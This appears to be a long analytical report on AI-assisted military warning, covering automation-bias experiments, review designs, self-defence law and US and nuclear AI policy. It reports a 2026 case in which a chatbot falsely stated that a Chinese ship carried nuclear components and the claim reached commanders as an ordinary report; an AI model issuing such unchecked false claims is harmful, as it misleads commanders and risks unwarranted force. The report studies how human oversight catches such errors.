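Rejecting warnings at random is no better than approving them all, because it removes real and false warnings in the same proportion. A sceptical reviewer helps only by rejecting false alarms at a higher rate than real warnings, which requires information that helps tell them apart.

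An analyst's review is a mere formality if the analyst sees only the score, has no time or authority to look further, or expects trouble for rejecting the warning. Such a review can do harm, because the commander hears that an analyst has confirmed the warning and may treat the confirmation as new evidence.

AI can also reduce the number of people who handle the evidence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, software that combines sensor data to identify targets. With 20 people, the corps matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. The smaller team may choose targets just as well, but far fewer people have a chance to notice something odd.

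### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it by giving a military task to 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only urban adults.

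Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft with some features hidden. A "team member" then usually offered a recommendation, and participants could keep their answer or change it.

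The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the survey said that testing and training were either extensive or still under way. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. These combinations made eight kinds of advice, and in a ninth condition participants got no advice.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn measured this background with an index that combined familiarity (having heard or read about AI), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming, or using applications that they recognised as AI). The table gives their estimates of how often participants changed their answers, with other characteristics held at the average.

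| Measure | Lowest level | Peak, in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The differences are fairly small, though, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right. Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from people who had done badly in the practice rounds. As their AI background increased, the share of their changes that were correct rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

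People who were good at the task also relied less on the AI. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. But participants deferred most often to a human analyst with extensive testing and training, so a staff that replaced its model with a respected expert could have a similar problem.

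This survey took place in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and its participants were not soldiers. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These are percentages of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for a cadet and 18 percent for a civilian, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

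This is encouraging, but it is unclear whether military training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the survey three years later than the civilians. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause, and want similar experiments with sergeants and mid-career officers. The cadets were also identifying pictures for a tiny amount of course credit. An analyst who has worked all night during a crisis may check less carefully.

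The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the survey described it as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it did not, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on accuracy because the advice was right or wrong at random. A false claim about testing could therefore mislead well-trained officers more than untrained civilians.

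Neither experiment measured what happens when a machine fails to warn and people do nothing as a result. This is also a form of automation bias, and it may be the more dangerous form for a warning staff. The border model gives no warning in about 9,891 weeks out of 10,000, and an attack begins in only one of those 9,891. Its users will learn to trust it when it gives no warning, and some may stop looking at the border themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

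### Rejecting correct advice

The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds and the civilians in 45.1 percent. They conclude that rejecting correct advice was far more common than following wrong advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

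These figures probably overstate the problem. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and got AI advice in about 44 percent of them, or about 519 rounds. The calculation uses 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and therefore changed nothing would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also say they cannot separate cadets' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own answers.

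Real accidents have involved both rejecting a machine's correct judgement and trusting a faulty one. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice with the Patriot favoured the automated settings. A general instruction to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would have made one kind of accident less likely and the other more likely.

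### A chatbot's claim about a Chinese ship

CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that the United States nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship that spring, during its war with Iran, because of a chatbot's mistake. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Many outlets carried the story, but they were repeating CNN, so their coverage does not corroborate it. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

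Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* gives the fullest account of how the mistake spread. A military analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals, and its output falsely stated that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to put the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

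According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report was formatted like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had produced its contents and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* adds that CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

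This was a false assessment of a cargo, not a forecast of an attack, so it doesn't show how often attack forecasts are wrong. If CNN's sources are right, it does show how people can lose track of the fact that a claim came from a machine as it moves up a chain of command. A chatbot inferred the claim from a manifest and some intercepts. In the report it looked like an analyst's finding, and commanders saw it as a reason to launch aircraft. The claim seemed more reliable at each stage, although nobody had added any evidence.

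A commander who reads a standard report will reasonably assume that an analyst has weighed the sources. If the report had included a note that a chatbot inferred what the cargo was and that nobody had checked the manifest, someone might have checked it before the aircraft took off.

Human review eventually caught the error, but only after the analyst and the commanders had missed it. The published accounts do not explain why officials looked again, so it may have been a routine check or luck. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. An error that nobody caught would be much less likely to reach the press, so this case can't show how often such checks succeed.

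### When human doubt was wrong

More doubt would have helped in the ship case, as Petrov's did in 1983. But rejecting every warning can do harm even when most of them are false. On the border, a reviewer who rejected all 109 of the model's warnings would be right 92 percent of the time. If those rejections kept the aircraft at their bases, the state would lose about eight times as much in attacks as it saved by not dispersing them.

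Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many people rejected correct warnings. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* surveys what prominent experts wrote, mostly in English, between late 2021 and the invasion. Many of them, and possibly a large majority, thought a full-scale invasion unlikely because it would do Russia too much harm. They expected long fighting, an occupation Russia could not manage, severe sanctions and falling support for the government at home. The head of the Russian Academy of Sciences' centre for Ukrainian research said Ukraine would become "another Afghanistan".

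The experts were right that the costs would be enormous, and Russia's leaders had plenty of information pointing to the same conclusion. But the experts underestimated how willing those leaders had become to take risks, and how badly they might misjudge them. The study traces a growing acceptance of risk from the attack on Georgia in 2008 through Crimea and eastern Ukraine in 2014 to the invasion of 2022. It also cites former Russian officials who describe a culture of telling leaders what they wanted to hear. Russia did not even move large reserves out of Western institutions before the war, and Western governments froze them as soon as it began.

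Evidence of risk-taking and misjudgement was much harder to find before the invasion than evidence that Russia cared about costs. Russia's earlier actions, such as assassinations abroad and interference in elections, could have been reckless or calculated. The researchers had also thought a full-scale invasion unlikely, for much the same reasons as the experts they studied.

The argument that a leader won't attack because it would do too much harm to the leader's own side is only as strong as the assumption that the leader sees that harm. Suppose a leader who sees it will never attack, and one who doesn't will attack half the time. Two analysts can agree that an attack would be a disaster for the attacker but differ in how sure they are that the leader sees this. An analyst who is 95 percent sure should put the chance of attack at 2.5 percent. One who is only 50 percent sure should put it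 at 25 percent, which on the border is enough to justify calling up the reserves.

Governments had other reasons for doubt besides the costs. Dagens' *How the CIA and MI6 predicted Russia's invasion*, which summarizes a 2026 reconstruction by The Guardian, reports that the false intelligence behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq had made several European governments wary of Washington's worst-case scenarios. Others feared that a strong public reaction would raise tensions. President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine worried that public alarm would damage the economy before any attack. NDTV, which also draws on The Guardian, reports that a full-scale war in Europe this century seemed impossible to many European officials.

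Some of this skepticism was reasonable. A government that has acted on false intelligence from an ally should give the ally's next secret claim less weight. American officials had also suggested dates in January and February on which no attack came, and people who doubted that Russia would invade in the spring of 2021 had been right. But the memory of Iraq was no reason to doubt commercial satellite pictures of the troops, and Zelensky was concerned about the harm a warning might do, which is separate from whether it was true.

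Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, recalled that those who doubted Russia would invade Ukraine "were simply convinced that such a scenario didn't make sense". General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, later said that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and thought Russia had other options. A machine's forecast, such as the one Rhombus Power reportedly made four months before the invasion, would probably have met the same objection.

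An analyst who is right about one question can still be wrong about the next. American and British analysts foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion but expected Kyiv to fall quickly, and many underestimated Ukraine's will to fight.

### Israel before 7 October 2023

Israeli officials also had warning signs before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, some of them from the night before. The army's own inquiry, completed in February 2025, blamed a decades-old "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Senior officers had underestimated both Hamas's capabilities and its intentions. *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) also reports that the army had grossly underestimated Hamas's capabilities.

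A panel led by a retired general, Sami Turgeman, then spent five months reviewing 25 of the army's internal investigations, Ynet reports. It also interviewed 80 officials. In its official summary, quoted by JNS, the panel concluded that the attack did not result from a lack of information and that the direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". The panel found that the army had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" but failed to interpret it or issue a warning, according to i24NEWS.

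That intelligence included a Hamas plan for a large attack, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall". At a General Staff meeting in July 2022, Brigadier General Yaron Finkelman ordered preparations for a war based on the plan, but nobody acted on the order, Ynet reports. Finkelman also concluded that Hamas could surprise Israel in only a few ways, such as disguising its preparations as a drill. The army later appointed a former general to investigate how it had handled the plan, according to The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel*.

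These findings came after the attack, when it was obvious which reports had mattered, whereas officers in 2023 had to pick them out from many others. Still, two separate reviews found that the main problem was how officers interpreted the information they had, rather than a lack of information. More verification would have helped little, because the SIM cards were active and the plan was genuine, but the officers' view of what Hamas intended was at odds with this evidence.

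A shared belief also makes additional reviewers less useful. If ten analysts all assume that Hamas is afraid to fight, their ten judgements are little better than one. A model might have avoided this assumption or learned it from the army's past assessments, and the published findings are not enough to determine which.

### Ways to organise the review

One way to try to prevent both kinds of mistake is to have analysts write down their own estimate before they see the model's. Every participant in both aircraft experiments worked in this order, so the experiments cannot show whether it leads to better decisions than seeing the advice first. It could even make analysts more likely to reject correct advice, because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

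This method also prevents double counting. Suppose an analyst sees only that the neighbour has moved blood supplies. The analyst should put the chance of attack at about 1 percent, and the staff can combine this with the model's warning to get 47 percent. If the analyst sees the warning first, their estimate will already be 47 percent. A commander who treats that figure as independent of the model and combines it with the warning again will arrive at almost 99 percent. The staff can avoid this by recording the analyst's estimate both before and after the analyst sees the model's result.

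Showing reviewers the model's inputs and sources has somewhat better support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to examine a machine's output critically and verify it independently. Explanations are less reliable, because those that were too simple or too hard to follow could make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. Reviewers may therefore benefit less from a fluent paragraph on why the model expects an attack than from seeing the satellite image and its date.

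In the ship case, officials found the error by checking how the report was made, which also supports this design. But sources help only if they stay attached to the claim. If software moves a chatbot's answer into a standard report, the report needs to record that a chatbot wrote the answer, what data it used and who has checked those data. Listing every input can also be a problem, because a reviewer with five minutes and 300 items will probably read only the summary.

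A third approach is to assign someone to argue against the prevailing view. The evidence for it from 2022 is indirect. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* finds that the more successful forecasters considered several causes at once and questioned their own assumptions, instead of relying on the facts that came most easily to mind. But they did so without an assigned critic, and the researchers already knew who had been right. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate department after the 1973 war, and Hamas still surprised the army fifty years later. That failure shows that appointing a dissenter doesn't guarantee that anyone will change course, though one case doesn't prove the method useless.

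If a dissenter objects to everything, the objection has a likelihood ratio of 1, so only the dissenter's arguments can justify changing the estimate. It helps if the dissenter has to name something the staff can look for. In early 2022, a dissenter in a sceptical government could have asked what Russia would do if its leaders expected an easy victory, and whether anyone had seen it. The dissenter also has to question the model when it gives no warning, because arguing only against warnings would have made the mistakes of 2022 and 2023 worse.

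Finally, the staff can record every override, meaning every case where a reviewer rejects or changes the model's result. A useful entry gives the model's and the reviewer's probabilities, the reviewer's reasons, the evidence consulted, and what happened afterwards. Neither aircraft experiment tested whether keeping this record improves decisions. Kahn and colleagues suggest that future experiments let people actively override the machine, which would at least distinguish deliberately rejecting its answer from sticking with a first answer.

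The model warns roughly once every two years on a single border, so a record of reviewers' decisions there would grow very slowly. A staff watching 50 borders would soon learn how often its reviewers catch false alarms, but it would need decades to learn how often they reject correct warnings, which would still be rare. Until then, the most sceptical reviewers would look best, because most of the warnings they rejected would be false.

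To learn sooner, the staff could run exercises in which reviewers judge disguised versions of past build-ups, some of which ended in war. The aircraft experiments worked in much the same way, with known answers and both good and bad advice. But reviewers who know they are in an exercise may believe in an attack more readily than they would in an ordinary week.

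## What do law and current rules require before force is used on a forecast?

The state on the border would need a legal basis for striking first even if every reviewer accepted the model's forecast. It can disperse its aircraft or call up its reserves at any probability of attack, because neither step uses force.

### Imminent attacks and possible ones

The United Nations Charter prohibits states from using force against each other. The main exception is in Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers and governments have long disagreed about whether a state may act before the attack begins. Some read the words literally and say it may not. Others argue that an older customary right to act earlier survived the Charter.

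They usually trace that right to the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the steamboat, which had been supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

Even those who accept this right disagree about how far it goes. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, argues that the right, if it exists at all, applies only when an attack is unavoidable and so close that the state has no time to try anything else. He says a merely possible attack never justifies force. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, describe a looser test that some lawyers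 favour, especially for cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction. It allows a state to act in the "last feasible window of opportunity", on the grounds that it may be too late to stop an attack once it is imminent.

A probability means little under any of these tests without a stated period. Suppose a model gives a 90 percent chance that the neighbour will attack within a year. If the risk is the same every week, the chance of an attack in the coming week is only about 4 percent. A 40 percent chance of attack this week is a far more imminent danger, despite the lower probability.

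Even when an attack is imminent, force must be necessary, meaning that peaceful alternatives such as negotiation, sanctions or a public demand to stop are not reasonably available. The state doesn't have to try alternatives that it can reasonably expect to fail. Its response must also be proportionate to the purpose of stopping the attack. Roscini points out that judging proportionality before an attack requires a reasonable expectation of the attack's form and how much harm it will do. A forecast that "ground forces will cross this border" doesn't provide that, because it covers both a raid by one battalion and a full invasion.

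### What a probability can prove

Deeks and colleagues expected governments to use machine learning to judge whether an attack was coming. They thought this could do some good, because models might encourage leaders deciding on war to compare the harm from false positives with the harm from false negatives. Health services routinely make this comparison, but Deeks and colleagues doubted that leaders do so in similar detail.

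Deeks and colleagues were much less sure that a model could predict an attack by one state on another. They objected that there are few past cases and that the circumstances of armed attacks differ so much that comparing them may be pointless. States also threaten force without meaning to use it, as Iraq did when it moved troops towards Kuwait in the 1990s. Deeks and colleagues suggested that states might need to wait for enough data before building such models.

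A government's legal views can also influence the forecast. A government that takes a broad view of self-defence would train its model on different historical examples from those a more cautious government would use, and might build in its preconceptions about particular rivals. When the model then rates a rival as dangerous, the government may mistake its own opinion for independent evidence.

The legal tests also depend on what this particular neighbour plans to do, while a statistical forecast largely describes similar cases. A model might put the chance of attack at 90 percent because nine out of ten armies in a similar position attacked. The tenth army looked the same and did not attack, and the forecast cannot show whether the neighbour is like the nine or the tenth.

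This objection can be overstated, because all evidence about intentions is uncertain, and the staff's verified indicators also produced only a probability. But a verified indicator is something the neighbour has done. Other governments can examine the photograph of the field hospitals, and the neighbour can explain or withdraw the hospitals. The neighbour has no comparable way to answer the charge that it resembles past attackers.

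A state that strikes first may have to justify itself to the Security Council, its allies, its own public and occasionally the International Court of Justice. Deeks and colleagues argue that none of them will accept "We went to war because the computer told us to." They criticise a system that reports only a 90 percent chance of attack, since leaders may act on the figure without understanding its basis. A better system would show the evidence behind the estimate, such as satellite images of troop movements, the stockpiling of weapons and the neighbour's past behaviour. Leaders could then add what they know and look for gaps in the evidence.

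Roscini also thinks a figure of 90 percent is not enough by itself and that the system must at least give the grounds for it. He cites the court's 2003 judgment in *Oil Platforms*, which held that the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective" and leaves states no discretion. A state therefore cannot rely on its own sincere belief that force was necessary, and it would be odd if it could rely on its software's forecast instead.

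Listing the inputs does not fully explain a forecast, because even a neural network's developers may not know how much each input affected the result. For a legal claim, though, the inputs matter more than their weights. If verified images show the neighbour's army preparing to attack, the state can argue from the images without relying on the model. A state whose case fails without the model has nothing that others can check. An unexplained forecast therefore gives a state good reason to look for evidence, but it is a poor basis for a claim of necessity.

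Governments hide their reasons for using force when they want to protect their sources, but a government that uses an opaque model may be unable to explain its decision even if it wants to. Deeks and colleagues note that openness can help persuade other states that force was legitimate, and cite Israel's strike on the al Kibar facility in Syria as an example. They also point out that a well-documented model could be easier to question than an official who relies on "experience" or "intuition".

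### Striking earlier because forecasts are better

Some lawyers would change the law in response to better forecasting. Grimal and Pollard (2022) argue in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* that AI systems should be allowed to authorise pre-emptive self-defence against grave threats that are not yet imminent. In Roscini's account of the argument, if a machine has analysed all the possible moves and calculated that an attack is inevitable, acting early could spare many civilians.

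Roscini first replies that this mistakes probability for certainty. World politics, unlike chess, is not limited to two players and a fixed set of moves. He also argues that better forecasting, even if perfect, makes an early strike harder to justify, because the further ahead a state can foresee an attack, the more time it has to prevent it peacefully.

The second reply is weaker when the state will lose its chance to defend itself long before the attack. For example, the neighbour might be about to move its missiles into bunkers that the state cannot reach. But the state would then have to prove that it was losing this chance as well as that an attack was coming, and a probability of attack is no evidence that it was losing the chance.

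In *Retaliatory sovereignty*, an article about Israel and Iran, Iruobe and Uhumuavbi (2026) argue that states increasingly base claims of self-defence on predictive risk assessments and algorithms, and that this stretches Article 51's limits on timing and evidence.

### If the forecast was wrong

The law is unsettled on whether a state acts unlawfully when it strikes to stop an attack that was not coming. On a strict reading of Article 51, the strike is unlawful however careful the state was. Another view would excuse an honest mistake if it was objectively reasonable given what the state knew at the time. The United States suggested a similar view after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and several other governments seemed to agree.

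Under either view, a state cannot blame the machine. Deeks and colleagues argue that a state is responsible for what its algorithms do, just as it is for what its officials do, and that it must test a system before using it, know its accuracy and limits, and keep overseeing it. If the state does all this, they accept that it may not be legally responsible for an error, because the duty of care concerns the process and not the result. A state that used an untested model would struggle to show that its mistake was reasonable.

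Having a model may also raise the standard of care a state must meet. States must judge necessity on all the information reasonably available, and Roscini notes that AI will increase the amount available. A government that struck after its own model gave a 5 percent chance of attack would need to explain why it disregarded that estimate.

### Testing two forecasts

Suppose the border state's model gives a 90 percent chance of attack in the coming week, but the staff looks for blood supplies near the border and finds none. On another occasion, the model gives a 40 percent chance, and the staff verifies that the supplies are there. In the earlier figures, the neighbour moves blood supplies before 90 percent of attacks and in 9 percent of the weeks when the model gives a false alarm.

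| | 90% forecast, no blood supplies found | 40% forecast, blood supplies verified |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack if the model had not used this evidence | 50% | 87% |
| Chance of attack if it had already used it | 90% | 40% |
| What the state can show other governments | The forecast and the model's record | Dated images of the supplies |
| Is a strike lawful if an attack must have begun? | No | No |
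| Is a strike lawful if an attack must be imminent? | Not on this evidence | Not on this evidence alone |

If the model has not already used the evidence, the lower forecast becomes the more serious warning. The 50 percent figure assumes that the search would certainly have found any supplies. If the search was useless, the estimate stays at 90 percent, but the state still has no evidence to present except the model's output.

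The lack of preparations also weakens the claim that force is necessary. An army that has not moved its supplies usually needs some days before it can invade, which gives the state time to mobilise, warn the neighbour publicly or go to the Security Council. This argument is weaker for a missile strike or a cyber attack, which may need few visible preparations.

In the second case, if the 40 percent already includes the blood supplies, the neighbour will probably not attack, so the state can hardly call an attack unavoidable. If the chance is 87 percent, it exceeds the 83 percent threshold for striking first in the earlier example, but that threshold was based only on weighing gains against harms. The supplies do not show when the attack will come or why lesser measures would fail. However, even a 40 percent chance is twice the threshold for calling up reserves, and the images give allies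 and the Security Council evidence they can act on.

### American rules for military AI

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle, and called for safeguards that include human judgement and control over the use of force. Roscini cites both statements. The affirmation in principle covers warning systems as well as weapons, but neither statement sets a test for when a warning is good enough to act on.

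The Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, issued the main recent American text, an AI strategy, on 9 January. In it, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He orders the department to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and to give three million staff access to AI models at all classification levels. He lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

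The strategy covers both intelligence and decision support, including AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". This is broad enough to include warning. The public text has no rule on how to check an AI-assisted warning or who must approve the use of force. The strategy also has a classified annex, which may contain such rules.

The 30-day target would make it hard to learn how well a warning system performs. The border model issues a warning about once every 92 weeks. If a similar system ran on a commercial model that the developer replaced every three months, it would go through about seven versions per warning. Staff would rarely see two warnings from the same version, so they would have to test each new version on past cases before relying on it.

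CNN's anonymous sources in the case of the Chinese cargo ship said there was no common standard for checking intelligence produced with AI. American intelligence agencies have general standards for expressing likelihood and confidence, which should apply whether a person or a chatbot drafted the report. But an analyst can phrase a probability correctly without checking where a chatbot got its facts.

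The department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, is stricter about explanation. Roscini quotes its requirement that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain a system's technologies and data sources. The directive covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, so it does not cover a model that only advises a commander. Hegseth has ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy.

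### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to make commitments about nuclear weapons, though most of these concern the decision to launch.

| Text | Commitment | Does it cover warning? |
|---|---|---|
| US defence authorisation act for 2025, section 1638 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and the need for human action to carry them out | Not expressly |
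| US Strategic Command's statement to Congress, March 2025 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use | Yes, through the word "informing" |
| Joint paper by Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Yes, in the same way |
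| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |

*On the Precipice*, a report by Hays (2026) for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the first two. Section 1638 is a statement of policy and does not require any particular test or second sensor. Strategic Command's promise goes further but is vague, because the human "in the loop" could be an officer who compares the radar and satellite data or one who only forwards a combined score.

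Higgins lists the United States, France, Britain and China, but not Russia, as having promised human control over the final decision to launch. Under Xi's statement with Biden, China could still let software decide whether its sensors have detected an attack, as long as a person decided how to respond. That person would have little real control if the software's assessment was wrong and there was no time to check it.

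In 2021, NATO's members agreed on general principles for military AI, including that it should be lawful, explainable, traceable and reliable. The principles apply to all defence uses of AI, including warning, but they don't specify how reliable a forecast must be or who must verify it.

### Would stricter rules cost too much time?

Hays wants American nuclear command to put resilience and redundancy ahead of speed. He thinks AI is promising for combining early-warning data, but warns that automation may lead operators to bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first report, or leave leaders too little time to think. His list of the most dangerous uses includes automated threat assessments and launch decisions that depend on opaque or unverified models.

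To prevent this, Hays recommends systems whose reasoning commanders can follow, with independent audits, attempts by specialist teams to fool the system, and continuous checks during use. He names proprietary software and excessive secrecy as the main barriers. He also wants systems that keep working, though less well, when a component fails. These proposals would be stronger than a promise to keep a human involved, because inspectors could check whether anyone had followed them.

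The argument against strict rules is that an enemy may not follow them. Deeks and colleagues quote a senior Obama administration defence official who argued that machines waiting for human permission would lose to enemy AI that did not wait. Cyber attacks can move faster than any person can respond. Higgins notes that an American president may have less than 20 minutes after a nuclear warning to decide whether to retaliate. A rule that used up ten of those minutes could do serious harm if the attack was real.

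Many of the proposed checks, such as auditing a model, testing it against deception and recording its sources, take place before a crisis, so they do not delay decisions when a warning arrives. Higgins argues that governments should use AI to give leaders more time to decide, not to rush them.

Checks that take time during a crisis matter most when the response would be hard to undo. In 1962 the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo while American depth charges were exploding nearby. Another officer refused to authorise it because he was not convinced that war had begun. He was right, and the need for his consent may have prevented a nuclear war. If he had been wrong, the crew could have died because of the delay.

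Deeks and colleagues suggest letting a machine respond to a cyber attack at once, but only with the smallest effect needed to stop the attack until a person can assess the situation. Any wider counter-attack would need approval from political and military leaders.

This is harder to apply to nuclear missiles, because a leader who waits may lose the weapons needed to retaliate. Hays's emphasis on resilience partly addresses this problem. If enough of a country's forces and communications can survive a first strike, its leaders can wait to check satellite warnings against radar, which gives them time to discover a false alarm.
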